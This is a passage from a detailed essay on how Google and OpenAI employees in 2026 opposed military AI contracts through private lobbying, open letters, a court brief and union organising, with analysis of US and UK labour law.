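Turner distrusted larger coalitions because Pichai could break one up without winning over every member. He could offer the most senior ones a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would no longer know who was still committed. They would doubt that leaving alone could achieve anything, and would stay. Nobody has shown that Google used bonuses to break up a coalition, but an engineer told Nolan that the company was giving some staff large retention and equity bonuses to discourage them from leaving.

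Suppose five researchers threaten to resign, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing a bonus to stay. If each will leave only if all the others do, the chance that they resign is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If each person who refuses the bonus will leave regardless of the others, the chance that at least three resign is about 94 percent. Bonuses are therefore most effective against people whose promises to resign depend on one another, so an organiser should ask each person what they would do if everyone else stayed.

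Relying on one person avoids this problem but creates a worse one if that person is unwilling to act. Before the lunch, Turner did not know whether Dean was ready to threaten to leave. The senior employees who had offered support were waiting for Dean to act first, so Turner had no comparable plan once Dean declined to lead the review body.

Even a credible threat from Dean might have failed. Google had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from its customers, and Pichai could reasonably have feared the same treatment more than losing his chief scientist. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway. But he argues that Google could then have walked away, and that a refusal by a company of its size would have encouraged others to resist.

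### How far to trust the account

Turner is the only participant to have described the campaign in detail. He does not quote private conversations without permission, describes them as briefly as he can, and tells readers to discount what they cannot check. He says the omitted material would have supported his case, but readers cannot count it in his favor without seeing it.

Other sources confirm parts of Turner's account. According to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*, the New York Times reported the petition at the time but counted more than 100 signatories, not 250. Both figures could be right if people were still signing. *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* (Field, 2026) also reports that Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who opposed the deal, said the company had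 neither debated it internally nor told staff about it, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). These sources don't confirm what Dean or Hassabis said to Turner, or why the policy staff stopped answering. Turner says the staff may have had a legitimate reason.

His conclusions about what executives did in private are weaker. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks the contract would otherwise contain at least some binding limits. That assumes the threat would have worked, which is the point in doubt. He also mentions one senior person who was working hard to stop the deal. That person's efforts left no public trace, so others could have done the same unnoticed.

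Some outside observers have been kinder to the executives. In *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Dean had done more than almost anyone else and should not take most of the blame. He also suggested that Pichai may have overruled Hassabis, though he faulted Hassabis for insisting that DeepMind's principles were unchanged. Field reported that Tyler Johnston, who runs a non-profit that monitors the AI industry, saw many signs that Dean and Hassabis may have personally opposed the deal. Johnston, too, was inferring this from public conduct.

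Turner writes that the association promised at the Paris conference to poll its members. In the remarks he reproduces, Russell was more cautious, saying that the association was "likely" to hold a poll and would try to do so if it had time. But the association's interim executive director told the audience that it would ask members for their opinions, and pointed non-members to the desk where they could join. Turner therefore had good reason to expect a poll.

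In May, Google did not respond to Nolan's request for comment on the deal. In August, a spokesperson answered questions about DeepMind's reorganisation and its talks with a union, but the resulting article contains no reply to Turner's claims. Neither Dean nor Hassabis appears to have answered them publicly.

Most readers who commented on Turner's essay admired him, but a few challenged his strategy. One called his expectations naively optimistic. Another doubted that Google would achieve much by defying the Trump administration, and suggested that the company could agree to the contract and then comply badly. Turner answered that the contract's terms left little room for quiet resistance. A third thought that the people Turner lobbied had less freedom to act than he believed. If so, better messages would not have helped, and Turner's essay cannot rule this out.

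### A different response at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff objected after their company announced its Pentagon deal, and they got a quicker response. Nolan reported that Sam Altman apologised for the deal, called it "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

OpenAI's employees had two advantages. Altman had publicly defended red lines and then announced the deal, so they knew who was responsible and could compare the published terms with what he had said. At Google, some staff had not heard of their company's deal a week after the press reported it. OpenAI's employees also had outside help, since customers were boycotting ChatGPT. Altman's response therefore does not show that internal persuasion works better at OpenAI.

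### Signs that a concern has stalled

Turner received friendly answers at several points, and they make it hard to say exactly when the campaign failed. An employee in a similar position can look for these signs:

| Sign | What happened to Turner | What to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody is named as the decision maker | Hassabis chose people to evaluate the proposal, but nobody said who could adopt it | "Who can approve or reject this?" |
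| There is no deadline | The policy staff spoke of months while Google was negotiating | "Can I have an answer before the company signs?" |
| Managers offer reassurance without a commitment | They predicted that Google would not sign, but promised nothing | "Will you put that in writing, or tell me if it changes?" |
| The employee has to keep the process moving | One policy official asked Turner to come back with updates | "What will you do next, and when?" |

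A manager may have good reasons not to answer some of these questions, especially during confidential negotiations. But a manager who takes the concern seriously can usually name the decision maker or a date for the next conversation. If a manager will do neither, the employee should assume that nobody is working on the concern.

It helps to decide in advance how long to wait for a private reply. Turner knew of the 8 July deadline, but Google signed more than ten weeks before it. An employee who does not know when the company will sign could allow two weeks, and meanwhile find out which colleagues would sign a joint letter.

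## Open letters, petitions and court briefs

Employees who get no answer in private can make the same request together. A joint letter shows managers how many people share a concern. It also gives each signatory some protection, since a company cannot easily fire several hundred people over one document, and US labour law may cover some of them. Organisers should settle the wording before they collect names, because they cannot change it without consulting everyone who has signed.

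### Choices in drafting a letter

An executive can agree to a private petition without seeming to give in, but can also ignore it with few consequences. A petition with hundreds of signatures may not stay private either, as the organisers of the one to Jeff Dean found. Publishing a letter gets customers, legislators and staff at other companies involved, but it also pushes the company to defend its decision in public, which makes a later change of mind more embarrassing. Organisers can combine the two approaches by sending the letter privately and naming a date on which they will publish it. The Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April 2026 left almost no time between sending their letter and press coverage of it. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared at 9:10 a.m. California time on the day they sent it.

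Named signatures carry more weight than anonymous ones because journalists can check them and managers can see whether people they value have signed. But they also give the company a list of its critics, so most organisers let people choose whether to be named. The Next Web reported that about two-thirds of the April signatories agreed to be named and the rest asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The anonymous option probably made the list much longer, but outsiders could not check about a third of the signatures.

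Someone also has to check that signatories work where they say they do, because the company could discredit the whole list by finding a few invented names. The February 2026 letter "We Will Not Be Divided" carried only the signatures of confirmed current employees, some of whom stayed anonymous to the public, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The easiest check is a message from a work email address, but it leaves a record on the employer's systems. A photograph of a staff badge or a colleague's confirmation avoids this. Organisers should delete any proof they collect after checking it, since a hacker or a court order could expose it.

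A letter should go to someone who can grant the request. Pichai could refuse a contract, whereas Dean could only press him to. Former employees have sometimes appealed to officials outside the company. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in April 2025 more than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI staff, warned California's attorney general that the company's planned restructuring threatened its non-profit mission. The attorney general has powers over charities, but nobody outside the federal government has comparable power over a lawful Pentagon contract, so letters about such contracts mostly go to executives.

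The hardest choice is how much to ask for. A narrow demand will attract more signatures and is easier for an executive to grant, but the company may be able to satisfy its wording while changing very little. A broad demand leaves fewer loopholes but loses people who object to only part of the contract. Both kinds appeared on 27 February. "We Will Not Be Divided" focused on two military uses, while worker groups including the Alphabet Workers Union and No Tech for Apartheid posted a broader letter that also covered immigration contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

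### "A Right to Warn"

The thirteen people who published "A Right to Warn" in June 2024 did not ask any company to drop a customer. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They also argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Barrabi (2024), in *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, quoted, and that the federal government did little to regulate them. They asked companies to make four commitments:

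- not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

A company could accept all four and keep all its contracts. Employees who later objected to a contract could then have done so more safely, especially since the signatories counted misinformation and inequality among the risks.

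Platformer pointed out that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness while giving few details. This made the letter less persuasive, but the signatories could hardly have said much more without breaching the agreements they were complaining about. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and mentioned its anonymous hotline. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to offer something like the anonymous channel, but only for catastrophic risks. The first commitment would have ruled out clauses like DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism.

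The letter had authority because of what its thirteen signatories had seen at work, and because some were willing to give their names. Thirteen people were too few to show what most staff thought.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The February 2026 letter relied much more on the number of people who signed it. Employees of Google and OpenAI began signing it shortly before Anthropic's deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms. They asked the leaders of both companies to "continue to refuse the Department of War's current demands", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. The demands were for permission to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people autonomously without human oversight.

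The signatories believed that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that its rival would accept. They wrote that this could succeed only if nobody knew "where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Their reasoning holds if both companies would prefer to refuse and are worried only about losing the contract to a rival. Each then needs some assurance that the other will also refuse, and hundreds of signatures from both companies provide a little. But a company that wants the contract whatever its rival does will find it even more attractive if the rival refuses. The employees could not tell which case they were in, and had no power to make promises for their executives.

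Sam Altman appeared to agree with the signatories. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that he told staff in a memo that OpenAI had the same red lines. OpenAI had its own deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks.

The letter's wording made it easier for him to do both. The signatories named two uses that their companies should refuse to permit, but did not say what a contract must contain to prevent them. OpenAI could answer that its announced red lines covered both uses. Google's contract later mentioned the same two uses in a sentence that may not bind the Pentagon. A demand for "enforceable terms that staff can read" would have been harder to meet in name only, though it might have attracted fewer signatures in two or three days.

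### The April letter to Sundar Pichai

By late April, Google employees knew from press reports that their company was negotiating over classified work. More than 600 of them, from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, signed a letter to Pichai on 27 April, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents.

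Google employees wrote in a letter that their closeness to the technology "creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). They were worried about lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but said their concern "extends beyond" these. Because harmful uses on a classified network could occur without Google knowing about them or being able to stop them, the employees concluded that the only way to be sure of avoiding them was "to reject any classified workloads", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026).

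This demand was much harder to evade than February's, because a company either has classified contracts or it does not. It would also have ruled out classified translation and logistics, which few people find objectionable. Turner thought the letter drew the line in the wrong place but signed it because, as he explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he considered that better than no line at all. His own proposal would have allowed classified work if reviewers with security clearances could check it. The April signatories' argument is stronger if the Pentagon would never accept such checks, which seems likely.

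The Next Web reported that more than 100 DeepMind staff signed a separate internal letter with a narrower request, asking that nobody use the laboratory's research or models for weapons development or autonomous targeting. That would still have allowed other classified work.

The letter came too late to have much chance of stopping the deal. Google signed at 4 p.m. that Monday, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That was between four and seven hours after Bloomberg first reported the letter, depending on which US time zone its source meant. Executives who were about to sign would have needed an extraordinary reason to stop, so the episode is weak evidence of whether the same letter could have influenced them in March.

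### Google's answer

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered in an internal memo on 28 April. "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote, according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026). He said Google supported the consensus that current AI tools were not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that he also argued that "staying engaged with governments" on national security and other matters would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies.

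Walker reasonably defended working with governments, but the employees had not asked Google to stop doing so. They had asked it to reject classified workloads, which would not have affected the Gemini agents for unclassified work that it had supplied to the Pentagon's workforce of three million the month before. Their main point was that Google could not see how the Pentagon used its models on classified networks. According to Miller's report on the memo, Walker did not confirm that the contract existed, promise a change of policy or more transparency, or explain how anyone would verify that the Pentagon kept to the consensus.

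Sofia Liguori, who signed the letter and later resigned from DeepMind, had already told Bloomberg that the company mostly responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders to sign good contracts, according to The Next Web. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal government's personnel office, called Walker's memo a "very different response" from the one Google gave in 2018, when it let a Pentagon contract lapse after a staff petition.

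Employees kept campaigning after Google signed the deal. By 4 May their letter had about a thousand signatures, one DeepMind researcher told Nolan. The researcher hoped to use the little leverage employees had to win a commitment to more transparency, a much smaller aim than stopping the deal but one Google could still grant.

### The employees' brief for Anthropic

Some of the same people also tried to influence a court. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, 37 engineers, scientists and researchers at Google and OpenAI asked to file an amicus brief supporting Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation*. Such a brief lets people who are not parties to a case offer the judge information or arguments. The judge can decline to accept it, or accept it and then ignore it.

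The non-profit Protect Democracy organised the brief. Eighteen of the signatories worked at DeepMind. Turner had recruited eight of them and also approached Dean, who became the best-known signatory. All the signatories signed in a personal capacity.

OpenAI and Google employees called the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "an improper and arbitrary use of power", according to Business Today's *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (2026). They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. According to Turner, although they worked for Anthropic's competitors, they also told the court as experts that its technical and policy concerns were legitimate.

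These arguments were about the government's treatment of Anthropic, so signatories did not have to criticise Google or OpenAI. That may have made it easier for an executive like Dean to sign. Employers can also file briefs themselves, as Microsoft (2026) did the next day in support of Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order. Unlike employees, who can mainly offer their expertise, a company can tell a judge how a government order affects its business.

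Dean's signature had no clear effect on the ruling. In her preliminary injunction, Judge Rita Lin mentioned the supporting briefs as a group and gave no sign that any particular signatory had swayed her. Because judges weigh arguments rather than signatures, Dean's probably mattered more outside the courtroom.

There is some evidence that it did. The New York Times reported on 18 March, in an article that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018. A former official familiar with the discussions said the Google signatures on the brief added to these concerns. The same person said some members of the Trump administration worried that Google might agree to let the military use its AI widely and then back out again.

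Turner concludes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that his recruiting made the Pentagon hesitate, but the evidence he quotes supports a weaker claim. One unnamed former official linked the brief to some officials' doubts. Turner quotes nothing saying that anyone delayed the talks, and Google signed 40 days later. Wariness at the Pentagon could even have hurt the employees' cause, because a customer who expects a supplier to back out has reason to demand terms that make backing out difficult. Google's contract denies the company any veto over lawful operations, but nobody has connected that clause to the brief, and the Pentagon was demanding broad terms from every supplier.

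The officials' reaction also shows that signing in a personal capacity does not fully separate employees from their employer. Google had filed nothing, but some officials took its employees' signatures as a sign of how the company might behave. Employees who want to make a customer nervous may welcome this, but their managers will probably notice it too.

Employees can rarely file a court brief about a contract, because there is usually no lawsuit when a company willingly signs a lawful one. They had a case to join in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon only because the company had refused the Pentagon's terms and sued over the punishment that followed.

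### What signatures show about staff opinion

Newspapers reported these letters mainly by their size. To put those numbers in context, the shares below use a workforce figure from AI Productivity's *600 Google Employees, Including Senior Leaders, Demand Pentagon AI Block*, which says Google has more than 180,000 employees. The first row covers, for comparison, a separate letter asking Google to end its work for immigration agencies. Benzinga's *Google Workers Call For Transparency* (2026) reported that letter three days after it was published. The first count of the February letter comes from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

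| Letter | Date of count in 2026 | Signatures | Share of Google's staff | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration contracts | 9 February | 1,002 | 0.6% | Benzinga |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | 27 February | More than 200 at both companies | About 0.1% | Axios |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | 28 February | 573 at Google, 93 at OpenAI | 0.3% | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
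| "We Will Not Be Divided" | 10 March | Nearly 900 at both companies | Under 0.5% | Nolan |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Late April | About 800 at Google, 100 at OpenAI | 0.4% | The Next Web |
| Classified work | 27 April | More than 600 | 0.3% | AFP |
| Classified work | 4 May | About 1,000 | 0.6% | Nolan |

The share at OpenAI was higher because the company is far smaller. If it had 4,000 to 5,000 employees in February, the 93 signatories were about 2 percent of them. Google's percentages also look small partly because most of its staff do not build AI models. The share of DeepMind's researchers who signed would be more informative, but the published counts do not include it.

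A signature count gives only the minimum number of employees who object. At least 600 people at Google, including directors and vice presidents, objected strongly enough to sign in April. Because signatories select themselves, the letter cannot show how many others agreed. If one in five employees who opposed the deal signed, about 3,000 opposed it, or under 2 percent of the company. If only one in fifty signed, the figure would be 30,000, or about 17 percent. Both rates are hypothetical, and the letter provides no basis for choosing between them.

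Employees who share a letter's views may not sign it because they are afraid, worry about their visas or have never heard of it. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that some staff did not know the April letter existed. Other non-signers may support the contract and see no reason to write a letter in favour of something the company is already doing. Neither executives nor organisers can therefore assume that the 99 percent who did not sign agree with them.

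Comparing letters by their signatures is risky because the counts depend on more than how strongly employees feel. The immigration letter collected a thousand names in about three days and the April letter took roughly a week, but the difference could reflect better organising or less fear as easily as stronger feeling. More Google employees signed the narrow February letter than had signed the broad April letter by the day Pichai received it. This may be because narrow demands attract more people, or because the February letter had been open for two months.

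A signature doesn't show why someone signed or what they would do next. Turner's name on the April letter counted as support for a demand he thought was mistaken. An executive reading the list could not tell which signatories would resign over the contract and which would be satisfied with a promise of more transparency. An outside polling organisation could find out both people's reasons and their intentions through a confidential survey of a random sample of staff. Google could easily commission one, but employees would struggle to draw a random sample without the company's staff list.

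## Unions, protests and refusing work

US labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even if no one has broken a rule. This protection is separate from the whistleblower statutes, and an employee who criticises the company alone lacks it. Whether it covers a protest about a customer depends on what the employees want and how they protest.

### What Section 7 protects

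Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to form unions and to engage in "concerted activities" for collective bargaining or "other mutual aid or protection". These rights also cover employees who have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected seven non-union machine-shop workers who had walked out because the shop was very cold. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act and can order an employer to reinstate workers with back pay.

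The Act covers most private-sector employees in the United States, including those on work visas. It excludes independent contractors, managers who set company policy, and supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. Many of the directors and vice presidents who signed the April 2026 letter to Sundar Pichai therefore probably had no protection under Section 7, whatever the letter's subject.

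Activity is concerted if two or more employees act together, or if one speaks for others or tries to start group action. An engineer who emails a manager about a Pentagon contract is usually acting individually, but asking colleagues to sign a petition about it is concerted activity.

If a protest about a customer isn't legally protected, the most likely reason is its purpose. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court let employees hand out a newsletter about the minimum wage and a state union law, although their employer controlled neither. But it accepted that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees to be protected. A petition against selling to the Pentagon because a weapon might kill civilians is mainly about people outside the company, while a petition asking managers not to assign anyone to weapons work without consent is about the signatories' own jobs.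 Employees can argue that having to build something they consider wrong is a working condition, but the Supreme Court has never accepted this.

Employees can also lose legal protection because of how they protest. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians whose leaflets attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. An open letter that criticises a company's product is therefore more likely to be protected if it explains how the criticism relates to the signatories' work.

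Occupying an office is riskier still. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court ruled that a company could dismiss workers who had seized two of its buildings, even though the company had broken labour law. Employees who stop work on the premises do not immediately lose protection. The NLRB considers how long they stayed, whether they stopped others from working or ignored a warning to leave, and whether managers offered to hear their complaint. In 2005 it decided that 83 workers at Quietflex had lost protection by staying in the car park for 12 hours, although their protest was peaceful and about pay and conditions.

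### The dismissals at Google and Microsoft

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. They wanted Google to drop Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week.

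Microsoft dismissed employees in several smaller groups between October 2024 and August 2025. The employees belonged to or supported No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign against the company's sales to the Israeli military.

| Protest | Employees' account | Company's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google sit-ins, April 2024 | The protest was peaceful and concerned their own working conditions, and Google also dismissed bystanders | Protesters took over offices and impeded colleagues, and Google confirmed that everyone it dismissed had been involved |
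| Microsoft lunchtime vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza, October 2024 | The event resembled charity campaigns that Microsoft allowed; the company dismissed two organisers | Microsoft ended their employment under its internal policies |
| Interruptions of Microsoft's 50th anniversary event, April 2025 | Ibtihal Aboussad told colleagues that she had not signed up to write code that violates human rights | Aboussad could have raised the concern privately and chose to cause maximum disruption |
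| Occupation of Microsoft president Brad Smith's office and protests on its campus, August 2025 | Microsoft had ignored earlier petitions and protests; it dismissed four people | The employees seriously breached company policies, and some had entered an executive's office unlawfully |

The Google employees who protested the Nimbus contract had a good argument that their campaign was partly about working conditions. Besides an end to the contract, they demanded that Google stop the harassment and silencing of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff, which is plainly a working condition. The occupation of Kurian's office is much harder to defend. Even if the NLRB accepted all the protesters' demands as protected subjects, Google could rely on *Fansteel* against those who stayed after managers told them to leave.

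Employees who were only near the occupation have a stronger case. Under *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964), an employer breaks the law if it fires someone for alleged misconduct during protected activity and the person did not commit it, even if the employer honestly believed the accusation. If Google mistook an employee wearing a campaign T-shirt in a common area for an occupier, that employee could use this rule, provided the NLRB treated the protest itself as protected.

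The vigil at Microsoft was a mild form of protest, held at lunchtime without blocking anyone's work. Its weakness is that a memorial for people killed in a war has little to do with the organisers' own jobs. Aboussad's complaint about the use of her code is closer to a complaint about working conditions, but she made it by interrupting an executive on stage.

The dismissed Google employees filed a charge with the NLRB at the end of April 2024. A charge is an allegation, which a regional office investigates. The NLRB's lawyers bring a case before a judge only if they find merit in the charge, and either side can ask the board's members to review the judge's decision. The board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025. It appears not to have published a ruling on either company's dismissals by early December 2026, so the outcome of these arguments remains uncertain. An employee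 has only six months after a dismissal to file a charge, so anyone who waits for those cases to be decided may miss the deadline.

### Refusing assignments in the United States

Section 7 gives little help to an engineer who only wants to decline one project. Employees can stop work altogether as a group, but they generally lose protection if they keep working and refuse certain tasks, which the NLRB treats as a partial strike. Ten engineers who refuse to adapt a model for the Pentagon while continuing their commercial work could therefore have less legal protection than ten who walk out over their working conditions. Even then, the company can hire permanent replacements for employees on an ordinary strike.

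A union contract could protect an employee who refuses work alone. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to take out a lorry with faulty brakes. The Supreme Court held that an employee who reasonably and honestly invokes a right in a collective agreement is engaged in concerted activity, even when acting alone. If an agreement let engineers decline weapons work, an engineer who acted alone in invoking that clause would have a similar argument.

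Google's American staff have a union but no such agreement. When the Alphabet Workers Union started in 2021, its goals included protecting the freedom to decline projects that conflict with its values, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Employees Start A Union* (2021). But it is a minority union, so it cannot force the company to bargain (Michigan Public, 2021). An American employer does not have to negotiate even with a union that represents 49 percent of its workers, according to Law of Work's *What is a Minority Union?* The employer still may not dismiss people for joining.

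American unions also take a legal risk if they organise a refusal to serve a particular customer. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, dockworkers refused to unload Soviet goods. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that their union had organised an illegal secondary boycott, a form of pressure on businesses outside the union's own dispute, and that its political motive was no defence. A company could cite that case against a union that told its members to stop doing work for the Israeli military.

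### The union drive at DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London want the company to have a legal duty to negotiate with their union, which the Alphabet Workers Union lacks. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 5 May that members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind had voted by 98 percent to seek recognition. Google answered that there had been no vote to unionise. Both descriptions are accurate, because only union members had voted. The result shows that the members were united, but not how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

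The campaign began with objections to the use of DeepMind's technology by the Israeli and US militaries. Its demands in May were:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by both militaries
- the return of Google's 2018 commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, which the company removed from its website in February 2025
- an independent ethics oversight body
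- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds

The CWU and another union, Unite, had already been campaigning together for recognition across Google's British workforce. They launched the campaign in response to layoffs in 2023, reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures, according to Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*. The campaign had not won recognition by the time of the DeepMind vote.

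The unions' letter gave DeepMind's managers 10 working days to recognise them or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated talks, Computer Weekly reported. On 19 May the company rejected voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). This began a period of 20 working days that the two sides could extend by agreement, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the independent body that can require an employer to recognise a union.

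Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. In May, Nolan put the figure at around 1,000 and the CWU at over 1,000, while Steinhorn gave 1,200 in December. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the May ones were round numbers and the office may have grown since. The number that matters is the size of the bargaining unit, the group of workers for whom the union would negotiate, and the CAC may have to settle it.

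On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that staff would vote soon, but gave no date. Several steps have to come before the vote unless the company gives in.

### How statutory recognition works

Changes to the law on 6 April 2026 made recognition considerably easier to win. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) sets out the stages:

1. **Request.** The union asks the employer for recognition. If the employer refuses, does not answer, or negotiates without reaching agreement, the union can apply to the CAC.
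2. **Acceptance.** The CAC checks that the application is valid and that at least 10 percent of the proposed bargaining unit belong to the union. The union no longer has to show that a majority would probably support recognition.
3. **Bargaining unit.** The two sides try to agree on who belongs in it. If they cannot, the CAC decides.
4. **Recognition or ballot.** A union with a majority of the unit as members can ask for recognition without a ballot. Otherwise the workers vote, and a simple majority of the votes cast is enough.
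5. **Method.** The two sides agree on how they will negotiate, or the CAC imposes a procedure.

In a unit of 1,200, the unions need only 120 members for the CAC to accept their application. The change to the ballot matters more, because the old rules required at least 40 percent of the whole unit, or 480 people, to vote in favour. Now, if 400 people vote, 201 are enough. The organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half the office will take part. The law does not require this, but a union that won with 201 votes would find it hard to persuade Google that it could organise an effective strike.

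The third stage could cause the longest delay. At the Wikimedia Foundation's British operation, the union and the employer disagreed over whether the bargaining unit should include managers, so the CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October 2026 and expected to decide by 20 November (Wiki Workers United, *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration*, 2026). DeepMind could raise a similar dispute over researchers who lead teams. In the year to March 2026, the CAC accepted the union's proposed unit in nine of the 13 cases where it had to decide the unit.

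Recent cases suggest how long DeepMind's staff may wait. The Central Arbitration Committee's (CAC's) *Acceptance Decision* (2026) on security and reception staff at OCS Group came 29 days after the application. At that pace, the CAC would accept the DeepMind application around 11 December, making a ballot before the new year unlikely. A contested case can take much longer. The CAC's *Recognition Decision* (2026) records that the CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025 and lost more than a year later.

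Since 30 October, British unions have had a legal right of access to workplaces to recruit members, and on 2 November a rival union, Prospect, announced an agreement to do so at Google's UK offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect wants recognition so it can negotiate over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. The access agreement doesn't give Prospect recognition, but if Google recognised it for any of the DeepMind workers covered by the CWU and Unite application before the CAC accepted that application, this could block it. Nothing suggests that Google plans to do so.

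### Why the company can limit the talks

If staff won the ballot, Google would still not have to negotiate over its work for the Pentagon. Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* limits compulsory collective bargaining to negotiations "relating to pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree to cover more. DeepMind's managers rely on this limit when they argue, as Steinhorn reports, that employees cannot negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on.

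In its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, Unite the Union asks for bargaining on pay, hours and holidays and mentions nothing else. When Google declined the DeepMind request in May, it also described it as a request to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The unions may have been following the wording of the statute, but Google can fairly reply that they requested only what the statute guarantees.

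Compulsory bargaining over "pay, hours and holidays" covers more than those words suggest. The airline Jet2 refused to negotiate with its pilots' union over most of a proposed rostering system. It argued that compulsory bargaining covered only rights that an individual worker could enforce, and in any case only "core issues" of pay, hours and holidays. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017) and required the airline to negotiate over most of the proposals.

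DeepMind's unions could use the ruling to support secondary parts of their demand. For example, whether the company may cut the pay or bonus of someone who declines a project clearly relates to pay. The ruling is harder to apply to the right to decline the project itself. Elsewhere the same Act defines collective bargaining much more widely, to include the "allocation of work or the duties of employment", but Schedule A1 expressly excludes that definition. Parliament therefore chose not to use wording here that would have covered a right to refuse work. Google's reading is probably right about what the law compels. It is wrong if the company means that the unions may not raise the subject, because the law lets the two sides negotiate over anything they agree to include.

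### What a right to refuse work would need

Google would therefore have to agree to discuss the right before it could grant it, and the unions would need a way to put pressure on the company if it refused. They have proposed "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. Under British law, a union can be sued for organising a strike unless the strike is mainly about employment matters and follows a ballot and notice. Those matters include the allocation of work, so a strike for a right to refuse military projects should qualify. A strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon contract might not, because a court could treat it as political. Staff who stop work unofficially generally cannot claim unfair dismissal if the company fires them for it.

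The organisers' strongest asset is that DeepMind would struggle to replace its researchers. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but said DeepMind's staff were not close to striking.

Steinhorn reports that the organisers want to be able to withdraw from work that might help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. If Google agreed, the main difficulty would be wording the rule. It could work for an engineer whose manager asks them to adapt a model for a drone, but it would be much harder to apply to a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning, because the Pentagon may use the improved model along with everyone else.

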